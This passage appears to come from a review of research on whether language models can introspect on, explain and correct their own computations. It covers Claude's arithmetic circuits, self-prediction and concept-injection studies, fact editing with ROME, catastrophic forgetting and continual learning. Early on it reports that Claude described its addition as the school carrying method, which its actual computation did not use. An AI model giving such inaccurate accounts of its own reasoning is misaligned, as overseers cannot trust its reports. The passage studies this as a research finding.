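- One estimated the size of the sum. Features for adding numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92.
- The other fixed the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activated a feature for sums that end in 5.

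Later features combined the two results. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like one entry in a memorised addition table, and the model uses it outside arithmetic too. For example, it is active when the model predicts the year of volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960, because 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that such features control the last digit.

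The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph shows a different one, with no carrying step and with a rough estimate that Claude didn't mention. Adding 6 and 9 does appear in both the reply and the graph, but every account of the school method starts with that step. Testing whether this part of the reply was based on the model's actual computation would require changing how the model adds and seeing whether its explanation changed too.

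Anthropic attributes the mismatch to the model learning the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but developed its method of adding because that method lowered the loss. The model may still have had access to information about its method. When a model writes an explanation, its attention heads can read the activations at earlier tokens, including those that produced the answer. But it also needs a circuit that turns these activations into a description of the method, and ordinary training puts little pressure on it to develop one.

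### Does a model predict itself better than others can?

If a model can draw on its internal states, it should be able to report things about itself that a different model can't learn by observing it. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking models about replies they had not yet written. For example, a model had to give the second character of its reply to a certain prompt, without first writing out the reply or any reasoning. If the model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the right answer was "u".

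Without training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. They tested all of them on six datasets left out of the training.

| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
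|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. Extra training examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. However, GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

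In a further test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of questions about itself. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it wasn't just repeating memorised facts about how it used to behave.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. In a single forward pass, a model may work out that it would reply "Fuji" and then find the second letter. This would explain why the models failed to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, since a whole story is too long to work out in one pass. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would make Llama change its answer (74.5% correct, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o).

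A model can use self-simulation to find out what it would answer, but not how it would reach that answer. Claude could do the sum 36 + 59, correctly predict that its answer would end in 5, and still describe its method wrongly.

### Self-knowledge or similarity?

A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it might predict its own behavior better than other models can, even without introspecting. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that Binder and colleagues didn't control for this. Song and colleagues compared 21 open models, including some that were nearly identical because they differed only in their random starting weights.

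Their main test used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured a model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave the two sentences:

Δ = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2)

They also asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English. If a model can access its own knowledge of grammar, its stated preferences should follow its own Δ more closely than a near-identical model's Δ.

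Both methods picked the grammatical sentence well above chance, so the models understood the question. But on the 294 pairs that divided the models, the correlation between stated preferences and Δ never exceeded 0.25, even within the same model. Models that were more alike predicted each other better, and a model had no further advantage in predicting itself. Song and colleagues found the same when models chose the next word of a text, including nonsense texts with no right answer.

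These models had no training in describing themselves, whereas Binder and colleagues' models showed little self-knowledge until they had it. The two results are therefore compatible if the ability needs training. But the similarity problem still applies to Binder and colleagues' main comparison, because GPT-4o and Llama are very different models. Barez and colleagues mention another negative result from 2026, in which models predicted their own sampling temperature no better than that of other models. (The temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is.)

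### Inserting a concept into the activations

Lindsey avoided having to find a comparable model by changing a model's internal state and asking the model about it. Lindsey derived a steering direction for a concept such as "bread", then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added the direction to the residual stream while the model answered.

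In a successful trial, the model reported an injected thought and named the concept. The report had to come before the model mentioned the word, so that it could not work out the answer from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. None of the publicly released Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions.

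The ability is unreliable. In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model wrote that it detected nothing and then that the ocean was calm. Lindsey also cautions that models may invent details, such as how the injected thought felt.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can explain its answer. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and then asked the model about it. The model described the word as an accident. But when Lindsey also added the "bread" direction to the activations before the word, the model described it as intentional. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations when it reports whether a word was intentional. With the direction added, its report was grounded in those activations but still false, because Lindsey had inserted the word.

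### Detecting a change without knowing what changed

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's main experiment with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported 3.6–53.9% of the injections and Llama 3.1 405B reported 4.3–31.7%. Neither model falsely reported an injection in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). Even at the best layers, Qwen named the concept on only 13.9% of trials and Llama on 12.9%.

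When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time. If it had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have resembled that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify it, and then make up the content. They compare this to an influential 1977 argument by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour.

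Part of the effect is a tendency to say "yes" to odd questions. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to report that a different model had received a thought as to report that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen reported in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so some of the detection was real.

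A model that detects only that its state is unusual may not be able to tell what caused the disturbance. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this by adding trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they often reported an injected thought in the added trials too. When asked to choose between a manipulated prompt, manipulated activations and no manipulation, the models could not reliably tell the two manipulations apart.

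Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned, from examples in the prompt, to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. A simple classifier given only the input words predicted the labels at least as well, so the models could have succeeded without using those activations.

Singh and colleagues think that strong introspection requires a representation of another representation. A simple rule could output "my activations were altered" whenever they exceeded a certain size. Its reports could be accurate and grounded, but the system would not be monitoring its thoughts in any interesting sense. This may not matter to someone who only wants a reliable alarm, but it matters more for explanations, because such an alarm carries no information about how the model reached an answer.

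### How the detection works

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced the detection in Gemma 3 27B to a two-stage circuit. Some features soon after the injection point respond to disturbances in many directions. They suppress features in later layers that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that a model can detect an injection but misname the concept.

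The simplest alternative explanation, that some concepts happen to lie along a single direction that makes the model answer "yes", can't fully account for the results. If it did, reversing the direction should make detection less likely. The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily and injected the difference between them, once in each direction. In 23.3% of pairs, Gemma reported a thought both times.

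Training that teaches models to deny having thoughts may hide much of this ability. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3%.

In these experiments, the injection usually continued while the model answered, but someone who asks how a model got 95 is asking about activations from earlier in the conversation. *Latent Introspection* (2026) comes closer to this situation, because it steered Qwen 32B only during an earlier turn. It still found signs of detection when the model was asked about it later.

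Smaller models did worse. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights. Ferrara altered the models' activations in some runs but not others, then asked them whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUROC was 0.5007, almost exactly chance.

A linear probe on the activations could still detect the change in two of the models, with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. Models had likewise failed to report arithmetic errors that probes could detect. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it tended to state lower confidence when Ferrara had altered its activations (AUROC 0.647). Training could supply the missing ability. After Ferrara fine-tuned a model to report such changes, it correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, even though the alterations used directions it had not seen in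 training.

### Training models to explain themselves

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, went beyond detecting changes and trained models to answer questions about how they work. They used interpretability tools to find the right answers to three kinds of question:

- What kinds of input activate a certain feature?
- How would activation patching change the output? For example, researchers might copy an activation from "Rome is the capital of" into a run on "Paris is the capital of".
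- Would the model change its answer to a multiple-choice question if they removed a hint such as "Hint: A" from the prompt?

The table shows how often models gave exactly the right answer about Qwen3-8B.

| Model giving the explanation | Effect of patching | Effect of removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

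Training made a large difference, and Qwen learned to explain itself better than Llama learned to explain Qwen. Li and colleagues take Qwen's advantage as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that other models lack.

Their results on features suggest that an explainer need not be the same model as the one it explains, though it seems to need similar activations. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of Llama-3.1-8B, described the later model's features as well as the later model did, scoring 77.0 out of 100 compared with 76.2. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, but 74.1 when Li and colleagues first trained a translation between its activations and those of Llama-3.1-8B. Strictly speaking, none of these models explains itself, because training changed the explainer's weights but not those of the model it described.

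In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by whether it predicts what the model will do when the prompt changes. Gemma 3 27B was asked to describe a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It usually described randomNum(10, 2) as returning numbers from 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. One explanation is that the names "max" and "min" caused the error, which predicts that neutral names should prevent it. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 replies to 1 of 30.

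Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such cases and trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved on new cases, on prompts from a different source, and on questions with planted hints. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results. The researchers do not claim that the models introspected, since a model could also improve by learning which wordings tend to mislead language models in general.

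Reading the activations was not an easy alternative. Karvonen and colleagues gave another language model three tools for interpreting the activations, including sparse autoencoders. With these tools, the model predicted the effects of the edits no better than it did from the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely indicated that one caused the other.

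### A network that transforms its own tasks

An explanation in words is only one way for knowledge to become available to a system. Knowledge in a network's weights is hard to manipulate, and representational redescription should also make this easier.

Lampinen and McClelland (2020), in *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks*, built a network that partly overcomes this. It represents each task as a list of numbers *z*, which it derives from examples or from a description in words. Another part, called a HyperNetwork, uses *z* to set the weights of the network that performs the task:

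output = *f*(input; *W*(*z*))

Here *W*(*z*) stands for the weights that result from *z*. Since *z* is a set of activations, the system can also take it as an input and change it. Lampinen and McClelland call such a change a meta-mapping. A meta-mapping *M* from winning to losing should give

*M*(*z* for winning at poker) ≈ *z* for losing at poker

They trained the system on winning and losing versions of other games. In one training step, it might receive the representations of winning and losing at hearts and rummy and infer what *M* should do. It then applied *M* to its representation of winning at blackjack, and training reduced the squared distance between the result and the system's representation of losing at blackjack. Afterwards, the system could apply *M* to poker and play to lose on its first attempt, although it had only tried to win at poker before. The same network that played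 the games also transformed the representations.

Lampinen and McClelland tried the approach on card games, polynomial functions, image classification and simple video-game-like tasks. The system often achieved 80–90% performance on new tasks without any examples of them. For the polynomials, they trained it on 20 meta-mappings, such as multiplying a function by a constant, and also tested it on 16 new ones.

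McClelland wrote in 2021 that *z* can be seen as a more explicit representation of what the weights contain. This partly answers Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's criticism, because the system can rework its knowledge of poker as a unit. But the system may still be unable to explain its play, since *z* is a list of numbers for the whole task and may not separate the steps of the strategy.

McClelland also thought something important was still missing. Karmiloff-Smith saw redescription as an active process that comes from the learner, but McClelland wrote that in this work Lampinen carried it out. Lampinen decided that winning and losing were worth comparing and supplied the pairs of tasks from which the network learned the difference. McClelland believed people can do this for themselves, but that no existing network architecture had captured the ability.

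### Is redescription still driven from outside?

Experiments that train models to explain themselves support McClelland's judgement. Li and colleagues chose the questions and took the answers from interpretability tools. Ferrara told a model during training which runs had been altered. Karvonen and colleagues gave much of the work to another language model, which looked for surprising behaviour and designed experiments to explain it. A person no longer had to investigate each case, but the network under study still did not investigate itself.

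The origin of injection detection is harder to reconcile with this account. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* examined versions of the language model OLMo 3.1 32B from different stages of its training. The model couldn't distinguish trials with an injection from those without one after its initial training on text, or after it was then trained to imitate good answers. The ability appeared after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one.

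The researchers repeated this stage in a smaller experiment. After training on the pairs, the model reported a thought more often in trials with an injection than in trials without one, by 14.4 percentage points. When they trained it to imitate only the preferred answers, it reported thoughts more often in the trials without an injection. Removing any one subject area from the training pairs did not remove the ability.

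This ability was a side effect of other training, like the nationality unit in Hinton's network. No one had chosen it as a goal or labelled examples of injected thoughts. Unlike in Hinton's network, the internal signal also affected the model's reports about itself. Gemma 3 27B evaluates its own answers before anyone asks it to, which may have a similar origin. Networks can therefore acquire some access to their own states without a researcher designing it.

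Detecting a disturbance is much simpler than reworking a skill, and the preference training came from outside the network. The models also reported injected thoughts mostly when researchers had told them to look for one. To provide evidence against McClelland's judgement, a network would have to learn a task well and then, without labels or a prompt to do so, form a new description of its method that it can use elsewhere.

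## Can a network's weights be corrected after training?

Backpropagation can continue to change a network's weights after training. The toy network with weights of 0.7 and 2.05 could take another training step whenever someone supplied another right answer. Developers freeze the weights because they want to test one version and then rely on it. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that a model that worked yesterday should work today, whereas one that kept learning could behave differently for different users. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job doesn't change its frozen weights.

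Freezing also avoids a technical problem, which is that a network can lose old knowledge when it learns something new.

### How new learning overwrites old

A simple network has two inputs, no hidden units, and the output *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂*. With both weights at 1, it gives the right answer, 2, for an old case with inputs (1, 1). For a new case with inputs (1, 0), the right answer is 3, but the network gives 1. Because *x₂* is 0, the slope of the error with respect to *w₂* is zero, so backpropagation changes only *w₁*, which rises to 3. The network now gets the new case right, but its answer for the old case is 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

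The network can get both cases right with weights of 3 and −1. Training alternately on the two cases would find those weights, but training on the new case alone does not, because the loss no longer includes the old one.

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen that showed how severely new training can disrupt what a network has already learned. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1 until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 that include a 2. Its score on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People also lose old associations when they learn new ones, but gradually.

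French attributes this loss to the shared weights, which also let a network generalise. If the old case in the example had used inputs (0, 1), the two cases would have shared no weight, and training on one could not have damaged what the network had learned from the other. Several early remedies reduced the overlap between cases in this way, but the networks then generalised less well. The loss is not always as complete as it looks, since some networks that failed every test on the old material relearned it very quickly.

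### Editing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to change a single fact without changing anything else. They first used activation patching to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Adding noise to the subject's tokens lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original activations only at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward blocks contributed much more at this token than attention did.

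Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix *W* of a feed-forward block as a store of facts. The block's hidden activations *k* act as a key that identifies the subject, and *Wk* is the information the block returns. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

- It averages the hidden activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over a set of short random openings, which gives the key *k*.
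- It searches for a block output *v* that makes the model answer "Paris" without much changing what it says the Space Needle is. The weights stay fixed during this search.
- It changes *W* so that *k* now produces *v*:

*W′* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ,  where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

The difference *v* − *Wk* is the desired output minus the current one. *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and the formula uses it to limit changes to the weights in directions common among those keys. In the two-case network, the new key is (1, 0) and the output must rise by 2. A change along the new key adds (2, 0) to the weights, which makes the output for the old case wrong. If *C* comes almost entirely from the old key, (1, 1), the formula adds almost exactly (2, −2), giving the weights that are correct for both cases. In a real layer the keys point in every direction, so the formula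 can only keep the total disturbance small.

The result is a rank-one change to the stored weights. Dherin and colleagues calculated a change of the same form for a prompt, but a prompt leaves the stored weights as they were.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false facts, such as the physicist Pierre Curie working in medicine, making each edit separately. GPT-2 XL then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the right answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100%, but its score on similar subjects fell to 40.4%. These tests are lenient, because they compare only two answers, and an edit can pass even if the model would write something else.

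Interpretability thus guided ROME's repairs, and they held on new wordings, but how much the guidance contributed is less clear. The edits generalised best in the layers that patching had identified, but He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, cite later findings that the choice of layer hardly affects whether an edit succeeds. Their own tests on GPT-J suggest how both can be true. Moving the edit from layer 5 to layer 20 lowered the success rate only from 100% to 94% on the original prompt, but from 99.5% to 73% on rephrased prompts.

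A person, not the network, decides that a fact is wrong and supplies its replacement. The edit also works in only one direction, so changing the model's answers about the Space Needle does not change its answers about Seattle's landmarks.

### Facts that follow from an edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether editing one fact in a model also updates related facts. For example, if the footballer Lionel Messi changes teams, the league he plays in may change too. The scores count only successful edits, and only questions the model could answer before the edit. ROME and two other editing methods averaged 38–66% across the models, including easy tests such as asking about the same person under another name. On logical consequences of edits to well-known subjects, ROME scored 5.5% in GPT-J.

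Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights with ROME, by more than 10 percentage points in one model and 29 in another. In roughly three-quarters of a sample of ROME's failures, the model gave a wrong answer other than its old one, produced unrelated text or said the answer was unknown.

He and colleagues offer an explanation based on timing. They asked GPT-J questions such as which country contains the world's tallest building, and had it answer without writing out any reasoning. The model must first identify the building, then its location. In one test, they edited the first fact to make the Eiffel Tower the tallest building. After such edits in layer 5, the model recalled the edited fact 92.5% of the time and the unedited second fact 90.8% of the time, but combined them correctly only 28.3% of the time.

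When they edited the second fact instead, for example by moving the Burj Khalifa to Spain, the model answered only 3.9% of the combined questions correctly. The model may not identify the building as the Burj Khalifa until after layer 5, where the edit is. Similarly, in Bertolazzi and colleagues' models, the right sum appeared after the layers that needed it.

He and colleagues then wrote the same fact into six layers, which raised the score for second-fact edits to 39.8% but lowered the score for first-fact edits to 23.3%. The share of similar subjects for which the model still preferred the right answer also fell, from 76.3% to 17%, and the model's output became repetitive. A fact in the prompt avoids the timing problem because attention can read it at every layer.

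### Correcting real mistakes, one after another

Most tests of model editing insert false facts, but the practical aim is to fix errors. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied six editing methods to questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly, with the correct answers from the question sets as the targets. The methods fixed 38.5% of the errors on average, compared with success rates of about 96% in earlier studies. ROME fixed 58.5%, slightly fewer than a fine-tuning method.

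The gap arose mainly from how earlier studies had scored answers. They gave the model each correct token before it predicted the next, so for the answer "Horacio Coppola", a model that got "Horacio" wrong could still get credit for "Coppola". They also cut off the output at the length of the right answer, which hid any false statements that followed. When Yang and colleagues scored the same ROME edits this way, the success rate was 95.5%.

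Those were single edits, each made to a fresh copy of the model. When the researchers made 1,000 edits in a row to the same model, the average success rate fell to about 10%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, explain this collapse by how far the weights can drift. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the upper limit on the size of the weights rises in proportion to the number of edits *t*. Methods that protect earlier edits have a limit that rises with 1 + log *t*, which is only about 29% higher at 10,000 edits than at 1,000. Liu and colleagues' own method has a limit that does not rise at all. After each edit, it gives the weights that would result from starting again with the original matrix *W₀* and making all the edits together, by minimising

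λ₁‖(*W₀* + Δ)*K* − *V*‖² + λ₂‖(*W₀* + Δ)*K₀* − *V₀*‖²

Here *K* and *V* are the keys and outputs of all the edits so far, *K₀* and *V₀* are the ones to preserve, and Δ is the total change. The method can keep a running sum of the key products instead of storing every edit, but it also needs a copy of the original weights. The equivalence is exact only if edits in one layer don't affect the keys in another.

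The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B when they made the edits one at a time.

| Edits made | New fact recalled | Recalled when rephrased | Other facts unchanged | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |

The method prevents collapse, but half of the edits fail when the question is rephrased. The score on other facts is very low from the start, even though the model's general knowledge barely suffers, probably because the other facts tested in this set involve subjects closely related to the edited ones, where the damage would be greatest. On a second set of edits, the model scored 84.5% on rephrased questions and 37.2% on other facts after 10,000 edits.

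Other teams have found different ways to prevent collapse. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) protect the directions that a weight matrix amplifies most, because a model's general abilities depend on them. They tested this with up to 20,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that methods with a particular normalisation step also withstand 20,000 edits, and that removing the step causes immediate collapse.

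### Training on the current task

Test-time training temporarily updates the weights for the input or task at hand, so the changes cannot accumulate as edits do. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) traces the idea to work on local learning in 1992.

In one version, the training signal comes from the input itself. Sun and colleagues used this method in 2020 to adapt an image classifier to distribution shift. For example, a program can rotate a photograph and train the network to predict the angle. The program sets the angle, so no person has to label the photograph. But the signal doesn't measure whether the network classified the photograph correctly, only whether it predicted the angle.

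In the other version, the task comes with a few solved examples, as the grid puzzles of the ARC tests do. The procedure then runs as follows:

- A program makes extra examples by rotating, flipping or resizing the grids.
- Backpropagation trains the model on these examples for a short time. It often changes only a low-rank adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, an adapter of rank 8 has 16,000 numbers to train instead of a million.
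- The adapted model solves the new puzzle.

Here the puzzle's writer supplies the signal as solved examples. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes several entrants that used this approach and predicts that it will become the main way for language models to handle tasks outside their training. That has not happened on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games with its weights frozen.

Small models may have more to gain from further training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.2-1B on eight ARC puzzles. It solved none when the examples were only in its prompt. The model then chose the settings for its own test-time training, such as which grid changes to use and how long to train, and made five attempts at each puzzle. It succeeded in 8 of 40 attempts (20%), and in 29 of 40 (72.5%) after reinforcement learning had taught it to choose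 better settings. The researchers selected puzzles that the model could solve with the best settings, so the result shows that a model can learn to configure its training, but not that it can solve ARC puzzles in general.

### Training data written by the model

The ARC experiment was one of two tests of SEAL, the system that Zweiger and colleagues built. In the other, a model had to learn a passage of text and later answer questions about it without seeing the text. The model first wrote a list of the passage's implications, which the researchers call a self-edit. If the passage gave the dates when a bridge opened and closed, for instance, the model might write how long the bridge was in use. Backpropagation then trained an adapter on these sentences.

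An outer loop trains the model to write useful self-edits. For each passage, the loop samples several self-edits, trains a separate copy of the model on each, and tests every copy on questions about the passage. The model then learns to imitate the self-edits that helped. With this training, accuracy on the questions rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the model's self-edits worked better than training text written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

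The method takes a lot of computation because every candidate self-edit requires its own round of training and testing. In the ARC experiment, 15 candidates for each of 11 training puzzles meant 165 updated models per round. The value of a self-edit also depends on the model's current weights, so earlier results go out of date and each round needs new candidates. The researchers tried more standard reinforcement learning methods, but training was unstable, so they trained the model to imitate its successful self-edits instead.

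SEAL comes closer than ROME to a network that revises itself, but people still control most of the process. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, though in practice the model supplies only training data and settings for a fixed update procedure. The reward comes from questions with known answers, as it did in the reinforcement learning that taught models to revise their answers. Once trained, the model can write self-edits for a new passage without such questions, but then nothing checks whether the update worked or the passage was true.

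Rewriting a passage in more useful forms resembles Karmiloff-Smith's redescription, except that the model redescribes a text in its input rather than knowledge it already has.

### Continual learning in 2026

Continual learning means learning a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. IBM's article groups the methods into three families. Replay mixes old examples, or imitations of them, into the new training, as alternating between the two cases did above. A second family adds new capacity for each task. The third, regularisation, limits changes to weights that matter for old tasks. The best-known regularisation method is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017.

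A simple penalty like this would not solve the two-case example. Training on the new case still leaves *w₂* unchanged, so one value of *w₁* has to fit both cases. If the pull towards the old value of 1 is as strong as the pull towards 3, *w₁* settles at 2, and both answers are wrong by 1. Replay finds the right weights but requires keeping or recreating the old data.

Google's Nested Learning instead lets different parts of a network change at different speeds. Its prototype, Hope, predicted text better than a standard transformer, but Goodhart says the results do not solve the problem of forgetting. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as predicting that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Researchers still treated forgetting as an open problem late in the year. In November, Liu and colleagues wrote that existing methods for sequential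 editing commonly break down after a few hundred edits.

Narrower industrial tasks look more promising. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. The model had to learn each new configuration from this data without getting worse at the earlier ones, and there was too much sensor data to make storing everything and retraining practical. Continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. The study used past data, but commercial products have begun to include the technique. MVTec has added continual learning to its software for industrial cameras, according to Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026).

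Many companies avoid forgetting by retraining in batches. According to *Continuous Training in Machine Learning*, a page by the data company Snowflake, a new training run typically starts on a schedule, when incoming data shift, or when measured accuracy drops. The new version replaces the old one only if it passes an evaluation. Snowflake cites a study in which 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset got worse over time. Their predictions often still looked normal, so someone has to compare predictions with what actually happened.

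Users of language models can provide this comparison without intending to. Datawizz (2026), a company that sells tools for training specialised models, announced a system that collects evidence of customer support errors. If an employee edits the model's suggested reply, the system uses the edited version as a training example of a better answer, and if a customer reopens a ticket, it counts the original answer as a failure. A wrong answer that nobody edits or complains about would produce no such signal.
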